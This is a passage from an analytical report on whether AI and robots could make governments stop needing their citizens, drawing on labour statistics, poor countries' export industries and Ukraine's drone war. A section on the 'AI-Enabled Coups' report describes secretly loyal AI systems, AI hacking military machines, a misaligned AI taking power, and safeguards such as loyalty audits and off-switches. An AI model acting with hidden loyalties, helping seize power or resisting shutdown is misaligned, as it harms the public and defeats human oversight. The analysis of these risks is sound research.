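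Trade may also protect people in poor countries. Harff found fewer genocides and political mass murders in countries more open to trade, and Esteban and colleagues found a similar pattern for mass killings, though other studies found no effect. Sanctions can hurt a government whose country sells goods abroad. If rich countries began making what they now import, they would have less of this leverage and might be less interested in using it. This could make mass killings within poor countries more likely, even without a foreign attack.

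Neglect requires far fewer conditions than killing. A government that stops paying for food and clinics avoids most of the cost *d* of a war and needs nobody willing to shoot. It can also deny that it has done anything. Anderton and Brauer count politically motivated and recklessly induced famines, such as Ukraine's in the 1930s, among mass atrocities, and the Hunger Plan was murder by the withdrawal of food. When a state takes people's grain or prevents them from leaving, neglect differs from killing mostly in method. Deaths come more slowly if the state only fails to replace lost wages, and nobody has to want them. The evidence on oil states and ordinary hunger suggests that this kind of neglect is much more likely than mass killing, and that it could do great harm in countries where nobody would plan a massacre.

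## Labour-market data from rich and poor countries

Neglecting workers saves a government money only once their work has lost most of its value. No country with reliable statistics had reached that point by late 2026, though employers had begun hiring fewer people for some kinds of work. The evidence is much better for rich countries than for poor ones, and best for the United States.

### American employment, pay and the labour share

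Unemployment in the United States fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, although analysts had expected an increase of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000, and the rate excludes anyone who is not looking for a job. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it. But unemployment would also stay low if people gave up looking because nobody would hire them, so pay is a better guide to whether work is losing value.

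American pay is roughly keeping up with prices. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% over a year in which prices rose 3.7%, a small loss after inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows a gain of 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, counting benefits such as health insurance as well as wages. Neither figure is close to the 64% fall in Korinek and Suh's simulated collapse.

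However, workers' share of what businesses produce is shrinking. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers businesses outside farming, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%, while non-financial companies' profit on each unit of output rose by 18.7%. This is a very small-scale example of workers getting richer while their share of output falls.

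AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because workers' share of output was falling long before companies used AI. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, attribute the American decline partly to technology and partly to workers' loss of bargaining power through weaker unions, changes in labour law and globalisation. More than half of business output still goes to workers, who pay tax on it, so a government that let their health and skills decline would lose a great deal of revenue.

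### Layoffs and young workers

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

The count misses companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts with other causes, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Another firm's count of announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in that time, so the announcements seem to depend on much more than the technology. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include the jobs the count misses, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month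 in June. Construction linked to data centres employed about 319,000 more people than expected from the usual trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The change is clearest among people just starting work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They preferred payrolls to job advertisements because AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

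Employment across the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. In July 2025 this gap was 15%.

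This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, while base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early warning signs and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. Some differences between exposed and unexposed jobs also began before ChatGPT. Still, the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high borrowing costs do not adequately explain it.

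Older workers have mostly kept their jobs, but those who lose them have trouble finding new ones. Goldman's economists found that workers aged 35 and over suffer most after an AI-related layoff, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

Governments pay for young people's schooling many years before they can tax their earnings. If graduates could not start careers, this spending would bring in less revenue, and a finance ministry might notice the shortfall before any general fall in employment. But the payroll study does not follow young people who were never hired, and many of them may have found other work.

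### What AI can do and what employers have changed

These effects are modest even though AI can already do a good deal of skilled work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by an AI system half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks that mostly involve software and have answers that can be checked. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

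AI companies have gone furthest in using these abilities. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company still employs its engineers, who increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it. It is unclear how much this speeds up the company's research. METR's investigators saw confidential evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but both they and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

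Employment has changed so little partly because a system that succeeds half the time needs someone to find and fix its wrong answers. Most jobs also combine several kinds of task. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of truck drivers, who also fill orders, load, unload and watch over the vehicle, so a self-driving truck does not replace everything they do. Many employers have also barely begun using AI. Lichtenberg cites survey figures showing that only a quarter of American workplaces used it in late 2026.

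A programmer whose job is now to check Claude's code is worth more to an employer than before, as long as the checking needs a person. This matches the early stage of automation in Korinek and Suh's model.

### How poor countries have used cheap labour

Most countries that escaped poverty in the past century did so by selling cheap labour to richer countries, usually in the form of factory goods. The columnist Matthew Yglesias describes this route in The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*. It has nearly always started with clothing, because sewing needs many workers and only simple machines, and because even a badly paid factory job can be better than subsistence farming. Countries then move on to more complicated products. Japan industrialised faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still, because each could import machines and knowledge and sell to customers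 who were already rich.

Since the 1990s, remote services have offered a second route. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine industry that answers calls, processes documents and runs computer systems for foreign companies employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion. That is about $21,000 per worker.

Both routes depend on foreign customers finding it cheaper to pay someone in Dhaka or Manila than to get the work done another way. If a machine becomes cheaper, those customers can leave without anyone in the poor country having adopted AI or wanted it, so the loss is a form of outside pressure.

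Like Drago and Laine, Yglesias expects rich countries to lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants. Admitting them would then mean sharing welfare benefits, which he calls "zero-sum redistribution from voters to nonvoters". People in poor countries could neither sell their labour from home nor work abroad.

### The case that poor countries would lose first

Korinek and Stiglitz show with a small model how technology that makes the world richer can make a whole country poorer. The world produces goods with capital *K* and labour *L*, and its output is

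*Y* = *K*ᵅ *L*¹⁻ᵅ,

where α is the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country has only labour, which it sells in the form of goods such as textiles. Automation raises α. This increases total output, as long as capital is plentiful enough for firms to want the new method, but it gives workers a smaller part of the total. For a small rise in α, wages fall whenever

*K* / *L* < *e*^(1/(1 − α)).

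If α starts at 0.4, the limit is about 5.3 units of capital per worker.

The table applies the model to an invented world with 400 units of capital and 100 workers. Half the workers live in a country that owns no capital, and the other half live in one that owns all of it.

| Labour share | World output | Income of the country with only labour | Income of the country with the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
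| 60% | 174 | 52 | 122 |
| 50% | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 10% | 348 | 17 | 331 |

World output doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but the poor country loses two thirds of its income. Wages in the rich country fall just as much, but its government can tax the owners of capital, who live there and have gained far more than the workers have lost. The poor country's government has no such owners to tax. The rich country could fully compensate the poor country with about a tenth of its new income. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global institution can arrange such payments, and that governments mostly look after their own citizens. They add that the loss could push people in the poor country below subsistence if they were already close to it.

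This is the most precise version of the claim that poor countries would suffer first. It doesn't require any government to be cruel, but it does assume that the poor country owns almost nothing except labour. Korinek and Stiglitz think China, which has built up a great deal of capital, could be a winner. The table also leaves out later investment, which could raise wages again unless land or minerals ran short.

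If machines fully replaced workers while minerals stayed scarce, the long-run gains in the model would go to whoever owned the minerals. Congo might then earn more from abroad while its people earned less. Yglesias fears a vicious form of the resource curse in such countries, because foreign companies would need the government's permission to mine but hardly any local workers. Anyone who seized the presidency would collect all the money. Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing implies the same danger.

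In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to first bring office work such as telemarketing and IT support back from abroad and automate it, because AI will handle language and data before it handles physical objects. Robots would take over factory work later. Since AI companies and data centres are mostly in rich countries and China, the profits would go there. The paper's definition of the Global South excludes China.

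### Call centres

Call centres offer an early test of this forecast, with mixed results so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62 quarterly readings since 2009. This looks like the end of a long expansion, and the decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about half of the workers who changed jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

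Yet the Philippine industry association reported a gain of about 60,000 jobs in contact centres and business process firms during 2025. Both figures can be right, because the association counts more than call answering. The worldwide decline also began in rich countries, where call-centre workers cost most, so companies may have been moving some of the remaining work to Manila and automating the rest with chatbots. The association does, however, have an interest in reporting growth.

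The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is now making labour easier to trade across borders, as an early translation tool did for goods on the shopping site eBay. That tool increased international exports by 17.5%, according to research that Fortune (2026) describes. A worker with AI translation can serve customers whose language they do not speak.

This kind of boom could be short, because the software that helps a Filipino worker talk to a customer in Germany is closely related to software that could talk to the customer without the worker. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has started to replace tasks once done by outsourcing workers in both countries. The Straits Times reports that Philippine employment is growing, but that it is difficult to provide enough entry-level jobs. The American payroll records also show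 trouble at the entry level.

Remote work is more exposed than sewing because replacing it takes only software. Remote work brings in $21,000 of revenue per worker, so customers would switch to an AI service that did the same job for $10,000 a year. In Bangladesh, the minimum wage for garment workers has been 12,500 taka (roughly $100) a month since late 2023. A sewing robot that cost $10,000 a year would have to replace more than eight of these workers to save a factory owner money.

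### Robots and the return of factories

A reader of Yglesias's column asked for evidence that robots would soon make textiles more cheaply than people in poor countries, but there is little so far. Cloth is hard for machines to handle because it stretches and folds, and clothing factories still rely on people at sewing machines.

The experience of the sportswear company Adidas is a reason not to expect too much of automated factories in rich countries. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of their technology at suppliers in Asia. The suppliers and skills it needed to make its shoes were already in Asia.

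Studies disagree about how robots in rich countries affect poorer ones. The economist Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015 and found that robots in American industry reduced employment in the places most exposed to them through exports. This is good evidence that automation in one country can take jobs from another. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, in work for the World Bank, found that a 10% increase in robots per worker in rich countries was associated with a 6.1% increase in those countries' imports from poorer ones. A factory with robots can produce more, so it may buy more parts and materials from abroad.

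Poorer countries can also adopt robots themselves. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that between 2018 and 2022, robots helped create about 2 million jobs for skilled workers in five large South-East Asian economies and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled workers. This was a net gain in jobs, but the losses fell on the people who would have used a simple factory job to move out of farming.

Automation may keep factories in China rather than bring them back to rich countries. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If Chinese factories can use machines to keep making cheap clothes and toys after Chinese wages have risen, this work need not move to Ethiopia or Bangladesh, the way it once moved from Japan and South Korea to poorer neighbours. Few existing workers would lose their jobs, but the countries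 next in line would never get the factories. Counts of layoffs or returning factories would not show this loss.

### The case that poor countries are sheltered

Studies estimate that AI could affect a much smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. The International Labour Organization, using a narrower measure in 2025, found that generative AI could affect the tasks of 34% of workers in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The differences are large mainly because more than half of workers in low-income countries farm, and many others work as builders, porters, cooks or street vendors.

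Poor countries also use AI less. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. Unreliable electricity, costly internet access and a lack of software in local languages slow adoption. Low wages slow it further, since an employer saves little by replacing someone who earns $1,400 a year.

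This shelter protects some people much better than others. A family that eats what it grows is largely unaffected by the price of office work. But a call-centre worker in the Philippines could lose her job if American and European companies adopt AI quickly, even if Philippine companies adopt it slowly. Export workers are a small part of the workforce in most poor countries, but they earn the foreign currency that pays for fuel, medicine and machines. In Bangladesh, clothing makes up more than four fifths of exports.

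A low score also means that fewer people stand to gain. In late 2025 the United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* that AI could widen the gap between countries, which had been narrowing for decades. Poor countries could fall behind without losing jobs if AI raised incomes elsewhere but not in those countries. That would be unfair, but it would not make their people less useful to their own governments.

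More optimistically, AI could make poor countries more productive before it takes away their customers. Yglesias notes that it could make good education, health care and planning much cheaper, and that industries could grow by selling to people at home. Another of his readers imagined villages pooling their money to buy a few robots and using the earnings to buy more. But computer chips, and often the fuel for power stations, come from abroad, so a poor country would still need exports to pay for them, which countries without minerals might not have.

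### Changes the statistics could miss

American wages could rise until shortly before they collapse, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Wages start out the same way in the scenarios where they keep rising, so a good year for wages in 2026 is not evidence for either outcome. The number of tasks machines cannot yet do, and how quickly it is shrinking, would be more informative.

Employers may also be delaying AI layoffs until a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's economists estimate AI could displace one worker in eleven, and say companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. In a growing economy, a company can afford to keep people it no longer needs. If that pattern holds, the next American recession will provide better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than the last several years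 of growth have.

Better robots could completely change the scores that make poor countries look safe. The scores measure what present AI can do in tasks such as writing, calculating and answering questions. A rice farmer scores low because a chatbot can't plant rice, but labour-replacing AI, by definition, could. The order in which countries lost work would then depend on the price of robots, local wages and who owned the land. Office workers in Manila and farm workers in Malawi might both lose their jobs, but decades apart.

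None of the governments in these figures has been able to live on AI income, either. Employment data can show that workers are still valuable, but not how a state behaves when they lose that value.

In poor countries, even an ordinary loss of work would be hard to detect. They have nothing like ADP's monthly payroll records for most workers, because most have no formal employer. Unemployment there is often low because few people can afford to spend months looking for a job. If a garment worker in Dhaka is laid off and goes back to help on her parents' farm, a labour survey will probably count her as employed, even if the family has lost most of its cash income.

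## Evidence from current wars and security forces

Employment figures cover only one reason for a state to look after its people. It also needs them as soldiers and police, and the war in Ukraine is the best current evidence on whether machines can replace them. By late 2026 both armies relied on drones more heavily than any army had before, yet Ukraine was badly short of soldiers and Russia was losing them faster than ever.

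People contribute to a state's military power in three ways. They fight, which includes carrying supplies and rescuing the wounded. They build and repair weapons. They also consent to orders, which have no effect until somebody carries them out. In a war against another state, a government worries mostly about having enough fighters and weapons. Consent matters most at home, because soldiers have more reason to refuse an order to shoot their neighbours than one to shoot invaders.

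### Drones and the counting of casualties

Small drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports a Ukrainian Defence Ministry count through late October, which averages about 1,000 soldiers a day. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said drones caused about 70% of casualties in both armies. Ukraine's government said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and it planned to roughly double that in 2025.

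Drones work less well in bad weather. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before, although an attack normally brings more soldiers into the open. One foggy day is weak evidence, but it helps explain why Ukraine still wants infantry in its trenches.

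All these figures come from people fighting the war. Ukraine gives its units points for recorded hits, which they can exchange for equipment. The units have to submit evidence, so the counts are better than guesses, but they also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) shows how far two Ukrainian counts can differ, since the General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 robots going back to 2022. The two counts may measure different things, because crews may repair a damaged robot and lose it again, but neither reliably shows how many robots Russia has lost.

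Figures for human losses have the same problem. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that October 2026 was Russia's worst month since the full-scale invasion began, and that Russia lost 2,980 troops on 8 November alone. Daily totals like this come from Ukraine's General Staff, and Russia does not publish its own. Ukraine's army chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his own side's losses had fallen by 25% in four months, even though his troops were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). Ukraine seldom publishes casualty totals, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

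If the Russian figures are even roughly right, they also show that being needed does little to protect soldiers. Russia depends on large numbers of infantry and sends them to their deaths anyway, much as the Soviet Union starved peasants whose harvests it relied on.

### Ground robots

Ukraine has begun to replace soldiers with robots, and is doing so fastest in supply and rescue. Its ground robots are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that a soldier drives by remote control. They completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The monthly number rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or about one mission every 80 seconds. Specialists check the records, but these missions are also part of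 the points scheme, so some of the growth may come from units reporting more of their missions.

In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) explains why robots took over this work first. A lorry can bring ammunition and water to a depot behind the front, but enemy drones make the last few kilometres so dangerous that units move the load to pickups, then to motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. One brigade raised its monthly robot deliveries from 30 tons to 300 tons in a year, and says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh made a 64-kilometre journey and brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days.

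In the same brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Bidochko concludes that the robots mostly replace labour and add little firepower. They also cost less to keep than soldiers. A speaker in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a robot as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job" that needs no food, water or shelter.

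Robots have had less success in attacks. In July 2026 a Ukrainian unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where commandos had raided in person two years earlier. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe doubts that this failure will matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A commander who loses 28 robots can try again the following week much more easily than one who loses 28 soldiers.

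These machines still depend heavily on people. AI helped the robot on the Kinburn Spit aim, and an AI-guided interceptor drone has shot down a jet-powered Russian attack drone. But most ground robots need a human driver, and people to load, charge and repair them. A photograph from November 2026 shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven into sand. Drones need crews too. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the pilots' skill.

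Armies also still need soldiers to take over when machines run out. Ukraine says Russia has lost so many ground robots that it is using troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. Both sides will need this reserve of people as long as each can destroy the other's robots in large numbers.

### The shortage of soldiers

Ukraine still needs recruits despite its use of drones. Some of its units are at half strength, according to *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The army has too few troops to fully exploit the openings its drones create. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk said he barely had enough people to hold his sector.

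In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister at the time said that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including many who are unfit to serve, and an army of about 1 million. The minister's figures are more believable than most in this war because they embarrass the government that published them. The new commander of one brigade says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* that it recorded up to 380 unauthorised absences a month in the spring. In a brigade of 4,000, that would be nearly a tenth of the soldiers in a single month.

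The government has responded partly by offering better terms. The Irish Times' *Ukraine's army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026) describes reforms that give soldiers financial incentives and fixed-term contracts, with a guaranteed six months away from duty afterwards. This is a small example of the bargain over military service that Andreski described. But the government also uses force. Recruiters stop men in the street and on trains, and deserters face up to 12 years in prison.

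Russia has also both forced and paid men to fight. It called up about 300,000 men in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. Since then it has relied mainly on signing bonuses worth several years' pay in its poorer regions, and in late 2024 it brought in more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers. A government that could fight with machines would have no reason to pay recruits so much.

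Drones have not reduced the demand for soldiers, partly because both sides have them. Ukraine's drones make each of its soldiers more effective, but Russia's drones cancel much of the advantage, and an extra thousand infantry can still decide who holds a town. This resembles the early stage of automation in Korinek and Suh's wage model, when machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Armies would stop competing for people only when an extra soldier added almost nothing, and neither army is close to that point.

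Drones have also moved some military work from the front line to factories. Ukrainian officials said in 2024 that the arms industry employed about 300,000 people. Factories are easier to automate than battlefields because machines there don't have to cope with jamming or mines, although Russia does bomb Ukrainian factories. A state might therefore stop needing people to make its weapons before it stops needing them to fight.

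### Soldiers who refuse orders

A ruler's power at home depends less on having enough soldiers at the front than on whether soldiers and police will act against their own people. A dictator facing a huge crowd usually sends the police first and calls on the army if they fail. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer studied forty such moments between 1946 and 2014, which they call "dictators' endgames" (*Mass Protests and the Military*, 2018). They included only mainly non-violent protests of at least 1,000 people that demanded a change of leader or system. The protests also had to have already met with serious repression, because the researchers assumed that the ruler's survival then depended on the army.

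Generals did not always obey dictators who faced mass protests. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* reports that some armies attacked the protesters. East Germany's stayed in its barracks in 1989, while those of Romania and Tunisia joined the opposition. Others removed the dictator and took power themselves, at least for a time. Croissant and colleagues find that the type of dictatorship and the army's record of human rights abuses explain much of how an army responds. One likely reason the record matters is that officers who have killed civilians fear what a new government would do to them.

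The forty cases leave out protests that the police crushed without the army's help and protests that never began because people were too afraid, so they cannot show how often obedient security forces keep a ruler in power. But they show that a dictator who needs the army to stop protests depends on soldiers who can refuse.

Larger studies also find that this choice matters. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that non-violent campaigns are better at winning over a government's own supporters. Campaigns that are likely to win may also find it easier to stay peaceful, so non-violence may not explain the whole gap. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth writes that defections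 by security forces greatly improved the chances of non-violent campaigns, but warns that defections may replace one part of a regime with another. In Egypt, the army helped to remove President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor two years later.

A machine built to obey would not change sides, and a ruler could benefit without fully automating the army. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers, 1% of them would fire on protesters, and controlling the capital takes 5,000. Only 1,000 soldiers are willing, so the protesters win. If drones and robots let each soldier do the work of ten, the ruler needs only 500 of those 1,000. The other 99,000 could still intervene, but they might hesitate to attack an armed force that already held the capital.

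The failures of robots in Ukraine offer little reassurance about this, because enemy drones, mines and jamming destroy many of them, and protesters in a city square have none of these. Machines that cannot take a Russian trench might still be able to clear a street. But governing a country also requires police to question witnesses, guard prisoners and collect information from people who trust them, and no country has handed all of this work to machines.

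### Seizing power without an army's consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, but that AI could let one person or a small group take over a country without it. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

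They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without making clear what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal and to pass that loyalty on to each new generation, until some of them were running weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack an army's machines or secretly build a private force. Controlling part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

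Davidson and colleagues say all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Ukraine's remote-controlled vehicles cannot do. They also expect armed forces to be cautious about giving weapons autonomy, but think a crisis or an arms race could overcome that caution. Ukraine's experience gives this some support, since its use of ground robots more than quadrupled within a year under the pressure of war.

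A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. This risk is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it protects the public only if the dictator believes in it. It also makes the outcome worse if the coup goes ahead.

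Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards meant to make a coup depend on many people again. They want AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and officers at several levels to command separate groups of autonomous weapons, so that no one person can direct enough of them to take over. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and auditors would search it for hidden loyalties. Engineers would build in simple off-switches that work even if the AI does not cooperate.

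Divided command is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because it keeps something like the consent that human armies provide today. Armies also use it already. Training weapons to refuse orders is harder, because generals may not want a machine that interprets the constitution for itself. Davidson and colleagues admit a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, though they hope other powerful people would resist.

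A more tentative proposal would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. This would directly preserve people's leverage over their own government. But governments could still use these weapons abroad, so the ban would reduce domestic pressure without protecting people in other countries.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

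A dispute between Anthropic and the US government has tested whether a supplier can impose limits like these. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for mass spying on Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

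On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

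The government has a reasonable argument that voters elect a president and Congress, not the managers of a software company, to decide how to defend the country. The weakness of "any lawful use" is that the law may permit a great deal. American rules on autonomous weapons come largely from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

Davidson and colleagues had hoped contracts would be a strong safeguard, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, but it could drop the company and discourage others from setting similar terms. A single supplier's refusal achieves little when competitors will do the work. It would matter more if every capable company had the same limits, or if Congress wrote them into law.

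Anthropic's surveillance limit also covers only Americans. A company or legislature that restricts what a government may do to its own citizens does not necessarily protect anyone else, and people abroad cannot vote for that protection.

### Weak states, rebels and great powers

Poor countries could gain or lose from these changes, depending on which machines matter most.

| Weapons | What a user needs | Who can get them |
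|---|---|---|
| Small piloted drones | A few hundred dollars each, trained crews, and parts that mostly come from China | Almost any state and many rebel groups |
| Larger armed drones bought abroad | Several million dollars each and a willing seller | Most governments, but few rebels |
| Largely autonomous forces | Advanced chips, leading AI models and factories that can replace losses | At first perhaps only the United States, China and some allies |

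Cheap drones have helped the weaker side in several wars. Ukraine, which has a much smaller economy and population than Russia, has used drones to hold off a larger army. In Myanmar, rebel groups used modified commercial drones in late 2023 to help capture large numbers of army posts. The army became so short of soldiers that it began conscription a few months later. Even Congo could afford many drones. Its 2025 military budget of $1.2 billion would buy 2.4 million of them at $500 each, but that would leave no money for crews to operate them.

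Access to drones could strengthen ordinary people's position, because a population that can buy or build them is harder to ignore than one with only rifles. It could also weaken a poor government that wants to protect its people, if armed groups use drones to seize mines or tax villages. Rebels may not treat civilians any better than governments do.

But governments have caught up quickly. Myanmar's army bought drones and jamming equipment from abroad and retook some of its lost territory in 2025. In late 2021 Ethiopia's government used imported drones to help drive back rebels from Tigray who were advancing on the capital. Neither country has an advanced arms industry. Tilly described rulers who relied on foreign patrons for weapons. With imported robots, rulers could rely on foreign patrons for soldiers too, and one with revenue from a few mines might be able to rent an army.

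The gap is likely to be much wider for autonomous forces. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. Davidson and colleagues think that very rapid progress could give a single country extreme dominance over all the others. They name the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one. A country without chips could still use large numbers of cheap drones, which can inflict heavy losses on an invader, as they have in Ukraine. But those drones need pilots, and their motors, batteries and magnets come largely from China, which has already restricted exports of some parts. Except for the few with nuclear weapons, poor states would have little else to deter an attacker with autonomous forces.

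Ukraine's army depends heavily on Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service, and has had to worry about losing access to it. A poor country's ruler who replaced soldiers with imported robots would be in an even weaker position. The ruler would no longer need the consent of the country's own troops, but would depend on a foreign supplier that could stop updating the robots or switch them off.

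## Evidence on who supports people without wages

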